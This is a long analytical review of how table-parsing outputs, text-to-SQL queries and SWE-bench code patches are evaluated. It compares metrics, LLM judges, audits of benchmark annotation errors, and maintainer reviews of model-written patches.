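Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, compared these metrics with human ratings. They collected tables from recent scientific preprints, along with the LaTeX typesetting code that produced them, and placed the tables on newly generated PDF pages. This gave them an exact reference for each table without the risk of human transcription errors. They ran 21 parsers on the pages and drew 518 pairs, each with a reference table and a parser's version of it.

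Three people rated every pair from 0 to 10, giving 1,554 ratings. They judged whether the values, the headings and the links between them were preserved correctly, completely and unambiguously. Horn and Keuper deliberately gave them no detailed rubric, so that agreement with a metric would not come merely from following the same procedure. The task requires care more than subject knowledge, because the two tables contain everything needed.

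The raters agreed fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and two raters differed by 1.2 points on average. Each rater's scores correlated between 0.84 and 0.93 with the mean of the other two.

Horn and Keuper then gave eight language models the same task. Each model received the LaTeX reference and the parser's table, listed up to five of the most serious errors, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The table shows how each method's scores correlated with the mean human score.

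| Method | Correlation with human scores | Cost per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TEDS | 0.68 | – |
| GriTS (content) | 0.70 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.76 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.78 | $0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.81 | $0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.91 | $0.36 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.91 | $0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.92 | $0.78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.93 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $7.60 |

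All eight judges did better than both metrics, and the second-best judge was the cheapest. The result did not depend much on the prompt. With a one-line prompt asking how well the two tables matched, the judges' correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. Their advantage was smaller in rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores. GriTS had a rank correlation of 0.77 (averaging its content and structure versions), and the judges had between 0.80 and 0.89.

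The choice of metric also changes which parser ranks highest. Horn and Keuper used Gemma 4 31B as a judge to score all 21 parsers on 451 tables. Mistral OCR 3 had the highest TEDS, 0.88, but the fourth-highest judge score. Qwen3-VL and MinerU2.5 both had a TEDS of 0.78, but their judge scores were 8.43 and 6.49 out of 10.

### The raters' hints and the judges' reference

The human ratings were not fully independent of language models. To help the raters find small errors in large tables, the rating screen showed them differences that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found. Raters who rely on these hints will tend to miss the errors the model missed, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

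Horn and Keuper acknowledge this for Claude and argue that the effect must be small, because two judges that did not help produce the hints scored only 0.01 to 0.02 lower. That argument assumes the judges make unrelated mistakes, but the five best judges correlated between 0.93 and 0.95 with one another, more closely than the human raters did (0.81 to 0.91). Hints from one model may therefore have steered the raters towards what all of these models notice. Only raters without hints could settle this. I would be surprised if the hints explained the whole gap between 0.70 and 0.93, given how plainly TEDS misjudges the example above, but they could explain some of it.

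The judges also had a reference, a correct copy of each table, which most users lack when they parse a new PDF. Horn and Keuper's result therefore supports using a judge to score parsers on a benchmark, but it provides little evidence about checking new tables without a reference. Their tables also came only from scientific papers, and the pages were clean and computer-generated, not scanned.

The 518 pairs covered every parser, from ones that lost most tables to ones that were nearly perfect. Ranking different versions of one table is harder. For *TABREX*, Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2025) made twelve altered versions of each table, six with harmless changes such as reordered rows and six with changed data, and had people rank them by faithfulness to the original. An LLM judge scoring from 0 to 10 had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the human ranking, about the same as exact match (0.46).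 TabXEval, which uses a language model to align the two tables before comparing their cells, reached 0.80 but gave tied scores 45% of the time. Anvekar and colleagues' own metric, which checks the table against a source text instead of a reference table, reached 0.75 with 14% ties.

### Choosing among eight versions of a table

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested judges that had no reference. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted an image of a table into HTML. The same model, acting as judge, compared the HTML with the image, scored it from 0 to 100 and listed the errors. The model then wrote a new version using the image, its previous version and the list. These steps were repeated until each table had eight versions.

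Kim ran the loop on 476 tables from FinTabNet, a collection of tables from the annual reports of large US companies, and 272 from OmniDocBench, which includes academic papers, textbooks and newspapers. Kim used the references only after the loop, to compute the TEDS of every version.

On FinTabNet, mean TEDS fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the eighth. About 42% of the tables got worse and 24% got better. On OmniDocBench, the mean barely changed. Choosing the best version of each FinTabNet table with hindsight would have given a mean of 0.810. The table shows the results when the judge chose the version.

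| Version chosen | Change in TEDS from the first version, FinTabNet | Same, OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth version | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random version | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Judge's highest score, earliest version if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Judge's highest score, random version if tied | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Judge's highest score, latest version if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Best version, chosen with hindsight | +0.019 | +0.026 |

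On FinTabNet, keeping the first version beat every way of using the judge. The judge beat random choice on both datasets only when ties went to the earliest version. TEDS tended to fall with each version on FinTabNet, so favouring the earliest version in ties would help there even if the judge's scores were uninformative. A statistical test could not distinguish the judge's scores on that dataset from uninformative ones.

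Ties had a large effect because they were common. When two versions of a table differed, the judge gave them the same score 49.1% of the time on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench. Even when their TEDS scores differed by at least 0.05, the rates were 42.2% and 23.6%. About 80% of all the judge's scores were 95 or higher.

A judge with a finer scale did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 tied on only 6% and 13% of the FinTabNet pairs, but the version they preferred had the higher TEDS only 55% and 46% of the time, which is close to chance. When asked to compare two versions directly, the original judge chose the one with the higher TEDS 48% and 49% of the time on the two datasets. Its scores were also unstable. When Kim had it score the versions of 39 tables three times, all three scores were identical in only 68.6% of cases, and the same version or versions scored highest every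 time for only 16 of the 39 tables.

The study's weak point is how it measures quality. Kim had no human ratings and relied on TEDS, which correlated only 0.68 with people's scores in Horn and Keuper's study. Soric and colleagues left FinTabNet out of their own benchmark because of its poor data quality. Kim also examined 48 of the errors the judge reported and found that 28 contradicted the reference, mostly over markup conventions. In one example, the reference puts a section label in an ordinary cell in the first column. The judge flagged this layout as an error, and the model turned the label into a full-width heading. TEDS fell, although many readers would accept either layout.

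Kim replies that scores also fell on a version of TEDS that ignores text, so the structure had got worse. But that version would penalise the wider heading too, so it cannot show whether a reader would be worse off. Some of what looks like bad judging is probably the judge preferring a different style from the one used in the reference. But the tied scores and the changing scores do not depend on TEDS, and they are enough to make this judge a poor way to choose between versions.

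Kim also found that the judge's comments did not cause the tables to get worse. On 99 FinTabNet tables, TEDS fell by the same amount whether the loop gave the model the judge's comments or only a general request to improve the table. In a separate test without comments, telling the model to change a table only if the image clearly showed a mistake cut the share of tables that lost more than 0.10 TEDS from 3.6% to 0.8%.

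### Why agreement on average does not give reliable choices

Horn and Keuper's judges and Kim's judges had different tasks as well as different information. Horn and Keuper measured agreement across many tables of very different quality, whereas Kim's judges chose between versions of the same table. An invented example shows how a judge can reach almost perfect agreement across many tables and still choose the wrong version of a table every time.

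| | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Table A, version 1 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Table A, version 2 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Table B, version 1 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Table B, version 2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Table C, version 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Table C, version 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99 because both the judge and the people scored A high and C low. But for all three tables, the judge gave the worse version the higher score. The correlation mostly reflects the large differences between tables, while only the small differences between versions matter when choosing a version.

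Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on chatbot answers. GPT-5 scored four similar answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 after removing each prompt's average. About 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time.

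Picking the judge's top choice gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given. Landesberg illustrates the harm from ties with four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, the choice is random and its expected value is 0.74.

Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the similar answers apart. Likewise, the 0.93 in Horn and Keuper's study may be accurate for its mix of parsers, which ranged from very poor to nearly perfect, but overstate how well the same judge would choose between two good versions of a table.

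Judges can sometimes choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5.2, the strongest of five judges that Landesberg tested on a smaller sample, had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and achieved 69% of the possible improvement. Comparing answers directly raised GPT-5's share from 21% to 61% when there were two answers, but did not help in a stricter test with four. Direct comparison did not help Kim's judge, presumably because it had no stable preference.

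How well a judge can choose between versions of a table also depends on how much the versions differ. Kim's loop produced an average of only 3.3 distinct versions per FinTabNet table, and many were nearly the same. When Kim replaced the model that wrote the tables with Claude Haiku 4.5, the first versions were much worse (mean TEDS 0.57), and the best of the eight versions averaged 0.70. On those 100 tables, the judge did better than random choice regardless of how ties were broken.

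People would also have trouble telling near-identical versions of a table apart if they scored each one separately, since Horn and Keuper's raters differed by 1.2 points on the same table. But a program can list the cells that differ between two versions, and a person can check those cells against the PDF.

### Scoring errors by their severity

Experts can also decide in advance how much each kind of error should lower the score. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ParseBench-2* at LlamaIndex, which sells a parser. Under their rules, an error that could mislead a reader, such as a changed number, must lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page is. A harmless change in presentation must not lower it. In the 40-node example, TEDS takes off 0.6 points for the lost decimal point and 20 for the header tags.

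Doulcet and colleagues made single changes to correct outputs and checked whether each metric's score moved as the rules required. A coding agent then revised the metrics that failed, and people reviewed the revisions. At one stage the table metric scored a change from 35 to 3.5 as a rewording. After a revision, the share of test tables in which this kind of error lowered the score by at least 10 points rose from 56% to 98%.

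The final score is the lower of two numbers, a measure of how much of the content the parser recovered and a cap that drops with each serious error. A parser therefore cannot make up for a wrong figure by getting the rest of a long table right. On a scale where 100 means that a metric always follows the rules, the table metric scored 87.8 with the cap and 50.0 without it. The best existing alternative scored 58.2.

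These figures favour the new metric, because Doulcet and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and tested the metric on the same kinds of change they used to develop it. Their company's parser also ranks first in the benchmark. The rules are at least explicit, so a user who disagrees with a penalty can change it and recompute the scores.

They also gave Claude Haiku 5.5 pairs of outputs to compare, along with the original page. It usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one. When both were faulty, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time, and it often preferred one of two outputs that differed only in harmless ways. Some of the 29% may be due to the model ranking errors differently from the company, whose rules it had not been given.

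## Database queries written from plain-language questions

A text-to-SQL system turns a question such as "Who has the highest score?" into SQL, the language that most databases use for queries. Many different queries can answer the same question, so evaluators usually run both the model's query and the gold query and compare the results instead of the text. Unlike TEDS and GriTS, this check gives no partial credit, so a result with one misplaced decimal point does not match.

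### Execution accuracy

The standard form of this check is execution accuracy, which normally uses a single database. Under the usual definition, given in *SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026), a question scores 1 if the two results match exactly and 0 otherwise, and the metric is the average score over all questions.

Most comparisons of systems use the Spider or BIRD benchmark. Spider's development set has 1,034 questions and BIRD's has 1,534. Many BIRD questions come with a note that explains a term or a calculation. BIRD's test set is hidden, so researchers do most of their testing and error analysis on its development set, whose gold queries are public.

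Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *FLEX*, illustrate how the metric goes wrong with the question about the highest score. The gold query is:

```
SELECT fname, lname FROM student ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1
```

The query sorts the students by score, highest first, and returns the first and last name from the top row, Emily Carter. The table shows four other queries that a model might write. The one with the extra column is invented, and the other three come from the paper.

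| What the model's query does differently | Result | Execution accuracy | Would an expert accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only students under 19 | Emily, Carter | Pass | No |
| Also returns the score | Emily, Carter, 98 | Fail | Yes |
| Returns the last name first | Carter, Emily | Fail | Yes |
| Returns everyone with the top score | Emily, Carter; Liam, Thompson | Fail | Yes |

The first query is a false accept. It passes only because this database has no students over 18, and it would return the wrong name if a 20-year-old had the top score. The other three are false rejects. The last is rejected because the gold query wrongly returns only one of the two students who share the top score.

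A question can also have two reasonable readings. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023) describes a Spider question that asks for the names of car makers with more than three models. One column of the database holds short names ("Ford") and another holds full names ("Ford Motor Company"). The gold query uses the short names and the model's query used the full ones, so the model's query was marked wrong, although a human evaluator accepted both.

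Running the queries on several databases reduces false accepts. A test suite is a set of databases with the same tables but different contents, chosen so that queries with different meanings will return different results on at least one of them. The model's query must return the same result as the gold query on every database. In the example, a database with a 20-year-old at the top would expose the needless age filter. Spider's official scoring uses test suites. No finite set of databases can prove that two queries always agree, and *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) still lists false accepts as the weakness of test suites.

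Test suites do not reduce false rejects and can add to them. If the gold query returns only one top student, a query that returns every top student will match it on any database without a tie, but fail once the suite includes one with a tie. Pourreza and Rafiei measured the effect by rewriting Spider's gold queries to return all tied rows and avoid a similar ambiguity in grouped results. This changed 206 of the 1,034 queries. The rewritten set scored 92.3% against the original gold queries, so a model that always handled ties properly would lose nearly eight points. The same exercise on BIRD gave 96.9%.

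Malekpour and colleagues propose supplementing the single pass-or-fail result with the share of returned rows that are correct and the share of the gold query's rows that the generated query returned. These figures show whether a query returns too much or too little, but they still depend on the gold query being right.

### How often experts disagree with the metric

Kim and colleagues had three experts, each with more than three years of SQL experience, judge 200 queries that two systems, SuperSQL and TA-ACL, had written for BIRD questions. Half of the queries returned the same result as the gold query. The experts judged each query independently and then resolved their disagreements through discussion. Before that discussion, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.79.

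The experts rejected 21 of the 100 queries that matched the gold result and accepted 17 of the 100 that did not. The paper's prose swaps the two groups, but its accuracy figures confirm the version given here. Execution accuracy therefore agreed with the experts on 81% of the queries, with a kappa of 0.62.

Those numbers also allow an estimate of how many of the two systems' queries the experts would accept overall. Across BIRD, the systems had an average execution accuracy of about 56.5%. If 79% of the matching queries are right, and 17% of the others are too, the share of correct queries is:

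0.565 × 0.79 + 0.435 × 0.17 ≈ 0.52

The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the average looks better than the individual verdicts. With only 100 queries in each half, the estimate could be off by five or six points either way.

### Wrong gold queries

Many of these disagreements come from flawed gold queries, which can cause execution accuracy to mark a correct answer wrong, just as a flawed test can fail a correct program. In 2023, Pourreza and Rafiei reviewed 102 Spider questions that two systems had both failed, judging the gold query and the two systems' queries without knowing which was which. They accepted 67.3% of the gold queries and 81.6% of those from DIN-SQL, a system that uses GPT-4. Questions that two good systems both fail are more likely to have bad gold queries, so the error rate across all of Spider must be lower than the roughly one third found in this sample.

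Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) carried out the fullest audit, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They examined BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of 498 different questions that BIRD's makers chose from the development set, and Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with much longer queries. The audit covers only 121 of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 questions because the benchmark's makers had published gold queries only for those.

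The audit began with SAR-Agent, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, which examined every question. It ran small queries to test one point at a time and wrote a report giving its reasons for any error it suspected. Two of the authors then independently checked every flagged case by running further queries and consulting outside sources, and all four authors discussed any disagreement. Finally, they searched for the same kinds of error in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added the errors that SQL experts from another team, Arcwise, had reported in 2024.

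A question counted as wrong if it had at least one of four types of error. The table gives an example of each type from BIRD and the number of questions affected. Some questions had more than one type.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not follow the logic of the question | It includes the end points of a range when the question excludes them | 77 | 37 |
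| The query misreads the database | An event's budget takes up several rows, and the query does not add them | 152 | 44 |
| The query or note gets the subject wrong | It treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, although K stands for kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean either of two columns | 78 | 18 |
| Questions with any error | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

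An ambiguous question is a different problem from a wrong gold query, since the gold query may correctly answer one reading of the question. Execution accuracy is still unfair to a system that chooses another reading. Excluding every ambiguous question, even those with other faults, leaves at least 185 questions with errors in BIRD Mini-Dev (37%) and 58 in Spider 2.0-Snow (48%).

Subject-matter errors do not always distort the scores. BIRD's note for the K-12 question defines K-12 as grades 1 through 12, so a system that follows the note will return the same rows as the gold query. The answer is wrong about the schools, but every system that follows the note gets the same score.

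The authors, who had built the agent, read its reasons before deciding what counted as an error. This raises the same worry as the unblinded reviewer in the study of rheumatology trials. They rejected 46 of the agent's 274 flags on BIRD, so they did not simply accept its reports. They may also have missed errors, because they did not check each of the 224 unflagged questions as thoroughly as the flagged ones.

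Other audits of BIRD have found fewer errors. For *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students independently reviewed 200 random questions from the development set, and two database professors settled disagreements. This review found 68 (34%) to be wrong. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 questions, about 27% of the development set, but left a gold query unchanged whenever a better version returned the same result. Zhou and colleagues report that published estimates range from 7% to over 50%.

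Much of this spread comes from what each audit counted. Ambiguity affected 30% of the wrong questions in Jin and colleagues' audit of BIRD, but Zhou and colleagues gave it as the reason for only 14 of the 166 errors in their full labelled set. The rest of the spread may be expert disagreement. The two PhD students, following the same instructions, agreed on 86% of the 298 questions in that set (kappa 0.73). An exact error rate therefore can't be determined, but even the stricter of these recent reviews found a wrong gold query or question in more than a quarter of cases.

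### Why careful annotation missed the errors

BIRD's makers used double-blind annotation, in which two people work on the same question without seeing each other's answers, followed by expert review. This procedure is good at catching slips, because two people seldom make the same one. It is much worse at catching mistakes in the material both annotators rely on.

BIRD describes one column in its database of California schools, `rtype`, as "unuseful". The column separates schools from school districts, and Jin and colleagues found that queries about schools need it. Two annotators who trusted the description would both leave the column out, and their agreement would seem to confirm that their queries were correct. The rheumatology reviewers seem to have shared a misreading in the same way.

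Other errors are not visible in the text of the query. A query that takes one row of an event's budget instead of the total looks reasonable and returns a plausible number. Someone has to look at the table to notice that the event has several rows. Errors of this type affected 58% of the wrong questions in both benchmarks. Annotators also need subject knowledge, because BIRD covers 37 fields. To count the drivers who finished a Formula 1 race, for example, they have to know that a driver who completes 90% of the winner's distance counts as having finished, even if the results list them as a lap behind.

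In November 2025, BIRD's makers released a new version of the development set after a second round of human review, led by five PhD students and industry engineers and drawing on a year of user feedback. Zhou and colleagues found that 47 of the 68 errors in their sample were still in the new version. They estimate that about 37% of the new version is wrong, compared with 39% of the old one, each with a margin of error of about six points.

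SAR-Agent's main contribution was to look at the data for every question, which few human reviewers have time to do. It averaged 5.1 steps and $0.44 per BIRD question. It found 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise's experts had reported. In total, it found 228 errors that Jin and colleagues confirmed, 42% more than Arcwise.

Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on their own 298 labelled questions. It caught 138 of the 166 wrong ones (83%) but also flagged 25 of the 132 correct ones (19%). Correcting a benchmark from its reports without human checks would damage some correct questions while repairing wrong ones, so it matters that people made the final decisions in Jin and colleagues' audit.

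Zhou and colleagues' own system, SALUS, has four language models write a query for each question. It compares their results with the gold query's and estimates which models to trust for each kind of query. On the same questions, it caught 154 of the wrong ones and flagged 15 of the correct ones. It did worse on errors that come from inconsistent data, catching four of seven, because all four models query the same faulty tables and their results are unlikely to differ from the gold query's.

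Both tools save experts' time by directing them to the questions where a model disagrees with the gold query. If the models make the same mistake as the annotators, it will usually go unnoticed, as happened when two annotators made the same mistake.

### How corrections change the rankings

To see how much the errors matter, Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set, changing 48 of them. They rewrote the gold query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the note in 17. In six cases they also added rows to the database so that wrong queries would no longer return the right result, which applies the idea of a test suite on a small scale.

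They then ran 16 open-source systems from BIRD's public leaderboard on both versions of the sample. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% (a relative change of +31%), and SFT CodeS-15B lost the most, falling from 56% to 52% (−7%). Systems moved by an average of five places in the ranking.

| System | Change in score | Rank on original sample | Rank on corrected sample |
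|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | +31% | 7th | 1st (tied) |
| GenaSQL | +27% | 6th | 1st (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | +29% | 14th | 5th |
| GSR | +3% | 4th | 13th |
| OpenSearch-SQL | Fell | 2nd | 11th |
| Contextual-SQL | Fell | 1st | 7th |

Jin and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how much correcting the questions changed the ranking of the systems. The ranking on the original 100 questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represented the benchmark fairly well. The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected questions was only 0.32, too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 systems.

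Part of CHESS's gain came from correct queries that execution accuracy had originally rejected. CHESS went from fail to pass on 26 questions. In 12 of them, only the gold query had changed, and in 11 of those 12, CHESS's original query already agreed with the corrected one, so the first evaluation had wrongly rejected it. Five of the 12 involved a missing `DISTINCT`, the keyword that stops a count from including duplicates. In the other 14 questions, Jin and colleagues had also changed the wording of the question or the note. This made CHESS's task easier, so those passes do not show that the original benchmark had rejected a correct query.

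CodeS passed two questions by leaving out `DISTINCT`, as the annotator had, and lost credit for them when the gold queries were corrected. CodeS is a fine-tuned model, meaning that its makers trained it further on examples of the task. Kim and colleagues suggest that such models learn to write queries like those in the benchmark's training data, which would explain why they have fewer false rejects than other models. Pourreza and Rafiei also found that a fine-tuned model repeated several of the annotators' typical errors. A benchmark with wrong gold queries therefore tends to favour systems that have learned its annotators' habits.

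One hundred questions is a small sample for ranking 16 systems. Each question is worth one percentage point, and a score near 70% has a standard error of between four and five points. The rankings changed because of the corrections, not because of sampling, since the systems answered the same 100 questions before and after. But a different 100 questions might have moved different systems up, so CHESS and GenaSQL may not be the best two.

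The corrected ranking also depends on how Jin and colleagues made the corrections. They revised each question up to three times to reach agreement with SAR-Agent, which may have brought the gold queries closer to the queries language models tend to write. Correcting only the SQL produced a ranking that correlated at 0.59 with the fully corrected one, so removing ambiguity from the questions changed the order a good deal. The added database rows made little difference (correlation 0.95).

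Zhou and colleagues approached the same question with a calculation instead of a rerun. Correcting one question can change a system's score by at most 1/1,534, and so can change the gap between two systems by at most 2/1,534. If 37% of the questions are wrong, 564 corrections are due. Treating these as independent and equally likely to favour either system, the standard deviation of the change in the gap is at most:

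2 × √564 / 1,534 ≈ 3.1 percentage points

A system must then lead another by about 5.1 points (1.645 × 3.1) before we can be 95% confident that it would stay ahead. On BIRD's development set, the top system leads each of the next 20 by less than that.

Zhou and colleagues call this analysis conservative because similar systems will often gain or lose on the same corrections. That is true, but the analysis also assumes that corrections favour neither system, which is doubtful when only one of them is fine-tuned. In Jin and colleagues' sample, the gap between CHESS and CodeS grew from 6 points to 29. If the errors consistently help one kind of system, even a lead of more than five points may be misleading.

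The official BIRD ranking uses a hidden test set that outsiders cannot audit. Malekpour and colleagues list a human score of 93% on it. Correct answers are marked wrong wherever the gold query returns the wrong rows, so a score this high means that either the test set is much cleaner than the development set or the people tested shared the annotators' conventions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the two sets have similar flaws, because systems with nearly equal scores keep the same order on both more often than the researchers' calculation predicts. They acknowledge that the calculation may exaggerate the noise.

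### Language models as judges of queries

An LLM judge can consider what a query means as well as what it returns. FLEX uses GPT-4o as such a judge. The model receives the question, the database structure, BIRD's note and both queries, and its other instructions depend on whether the queries return matching results.

If the generated query and the gold query return the same results, the judge does not see them and looks for faults that may not affect the results on this database, such as a wrong filter or a failure to allow for ties. If the results differ, the judge sees both sets and considers whether the difference is harmless, whether the question can reasonably be read another way, and whether the gold query is wrong. When Kim and colleagues showed the judge the results in both cases, it agreed less with the experts, apparently because matching results made it too ready to accept a query.

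FLEX agreed with the experts on 93.5% of the 200 queries they had judged. Its kappa was 0.87, compared with 0.62 for execution accuracy and 0.52 to 0.61 for earlier LLM judges. Kim and colleagues compared versions of the prompt on the same 200 queries, so the 0.87 may somewhat overstate how well the version they chose agrees with experts.

Without the gold query, the judge's kappa fell to 0.29. The drop is striking given how many gold queries are wrong, but presumably even a faulty one helps the judge identify the relevant tables and columns. *ROSE* describes a way to use the gold query without assuming it is correct. One model first judges whether the query answers the question, and a second then uses the gold query as evidence to challenge that judgement. On a validation set built to match expert verdicts, this method's kappa was nearly 24% higher than the next-best metric's.

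Kim and colleagues rescored 50 models with FLEX. The average score rose by about 2.6 points on both Spider and BIRD, and they conclude that execution accuracy underestimates most models. Their own expert verdicts do not support this for the two systems in the sample, SuperSQL and TA-ACL. FLEX scored them at 64.1% and 60.0%, an average of 62%, whereas the experts' verdicts imply about 52%.

This is probably because 12 of FLEX's 13 disagreements with the experts were over queries whose results matched the gold query's. If FLEX wrongly accepted most of these, that would explain much of the difference. Matching results also make up a larger share of a real set of queries than of the balanced sample, which gives this kind of error more weight. So a judge can agree closely with experts on a balanced sample and still give a poor estimate of a system's overall accuracy.

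Company databases are a harder test than academic benchmarks. *BADGER* (Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the consultancy Merkle for checking queries on its clients' data, where two correct results often differ in column names or rounding. A language model matches the columns in the two results, and a fixed program then compares the values. Once the columns are paired, the same results always get the same score.

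Three experts labelled 150 client queries and were unanimous on 82% of them (Fleiss' kappa 0.75). The verdicts of Merkle's tool had a kappa of 0.72 with the expert labels, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.60 to 0.82, so the tool agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Merkle tested its own product on private data, so nobody else can repeat the test.

In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026), two data engineers compared pairs of queries for an Amazon database, one from the paper's new system and one from a simpler system, without knowing which was which. They preferred the new system on 70% of 35 questions and the simpler one on 10%, with the rest tied. An LLM judge made the same comparisons and agreed with the engineers on 83% of the cases where they had a clear preference.

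That is a weak result for the judge. When the engineers had a preference, they chose the new system 87.5% of the time, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them just as often. The judge declared a tie on only 4% of the questions, compared with the engineers' 20%. These figures are rough because there were only 35 questions. They also measure only which of two queries is better, and the better one may still be wrong.

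Akgül and colleagues make a good case that a single gold query is often not enough to evaluate answers to business questions. They used a language model to classify the 209 questions in BEAVER, a benchmark drawn from company and university databases, and it labelled 45% as open-ended. One of their examples of an open-ended request is "Show top performing products", which doesn't specify how many products to show or how to measure performance. With a single gold query, execution accuracy can accept only one of the reasonable answers.

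They also argue that their system's queries match or exceed the gold queries on the open-ended questions. An LLM judge scoring each query separately gave the system an average of 9.00 out of 10 and the gold queries 8.85. But when the judge compared the two queries side by side, it chose the gold query 61% of the time and the system's 28%. The engineers judged only the Amazon questions, so the study has no expert judgements that could resolve this contradiction.

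## Code changes judged by tests and by maintainers

Evaluators check a code change by running it, much as they do a database query. Tests replace the gold query and can be wrong in the same way.

People also judge code changes and decide which ones go into real software. Many public software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a problem (an issue) or propose a change (a pull request). The project's maintainers, the programmers responsible for its code, read each proposal and either merge it into the project or ask for changes.

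### How SWE-bench grades a change

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for code changes, takes its tasks from issues already fixed in 12 Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and it writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. It sees neither the human fix, called the gold patch, nor the tests, which come from the pull request that fixed the issue and from the project's existing tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests.

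| Set of tests | Result before the fix | Result after a correct fix | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass | Fail | Pass | Shows that the patch solves the problem |
| Pass-to-pass | Pass | Pass | Shows that the patch has not broken anything else |

A patch resolves the task only if every test in both sets passes. In one simple task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test runs the function on that text and checks the answer, so any correct fix should pass.

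Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes its tests, and correct only if it does what the issue asks. A correct patch can differ from the gold patch, which is the developers' fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed from the developers' code.

Most published scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers screened for fairness in 2024. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how AI companies put the score in their launch announcements and their customers used it to choose products. A director who reads "70%" may assume the model can fix 70% of a team's bugs.

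### Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a study of this question in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers from three projects that supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one maintains pytest (a testing tool).

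The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. Each patch appeared on GitHub as an ordinary pull request, in a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had got towards being mergeable.

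Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study did not measure agreement between reviewers. METR dealt with this by mixing in 47 of the gold patches, all of which maintainers had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these but rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most rejections were probably over small points on which maintainers differ.

METR therefore expressed every score as a share of this human baseline. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the issues, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. The average gap between the test score and the adjusted maintainer score was 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

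| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% |
| AI patches, raw | about 57.6% | about 22.7% |
| AI patches, as a share of the human result | about 57.6% | about 33.4% |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests (22.7/57.6), compared with 68% of human patches. After adjusting for how often maintainers rejected human patches, about four in ten of the passing AI patches were not good enough to merge. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

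The baseline is the least certain number in this calculation. It comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. The gap would shrink to about 16 points at 55% and grow to about 30 at 81%. Some reviewers may also have recognised gold patches that were already in their project. If so, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. Neither problem is large enough to remove the gap.

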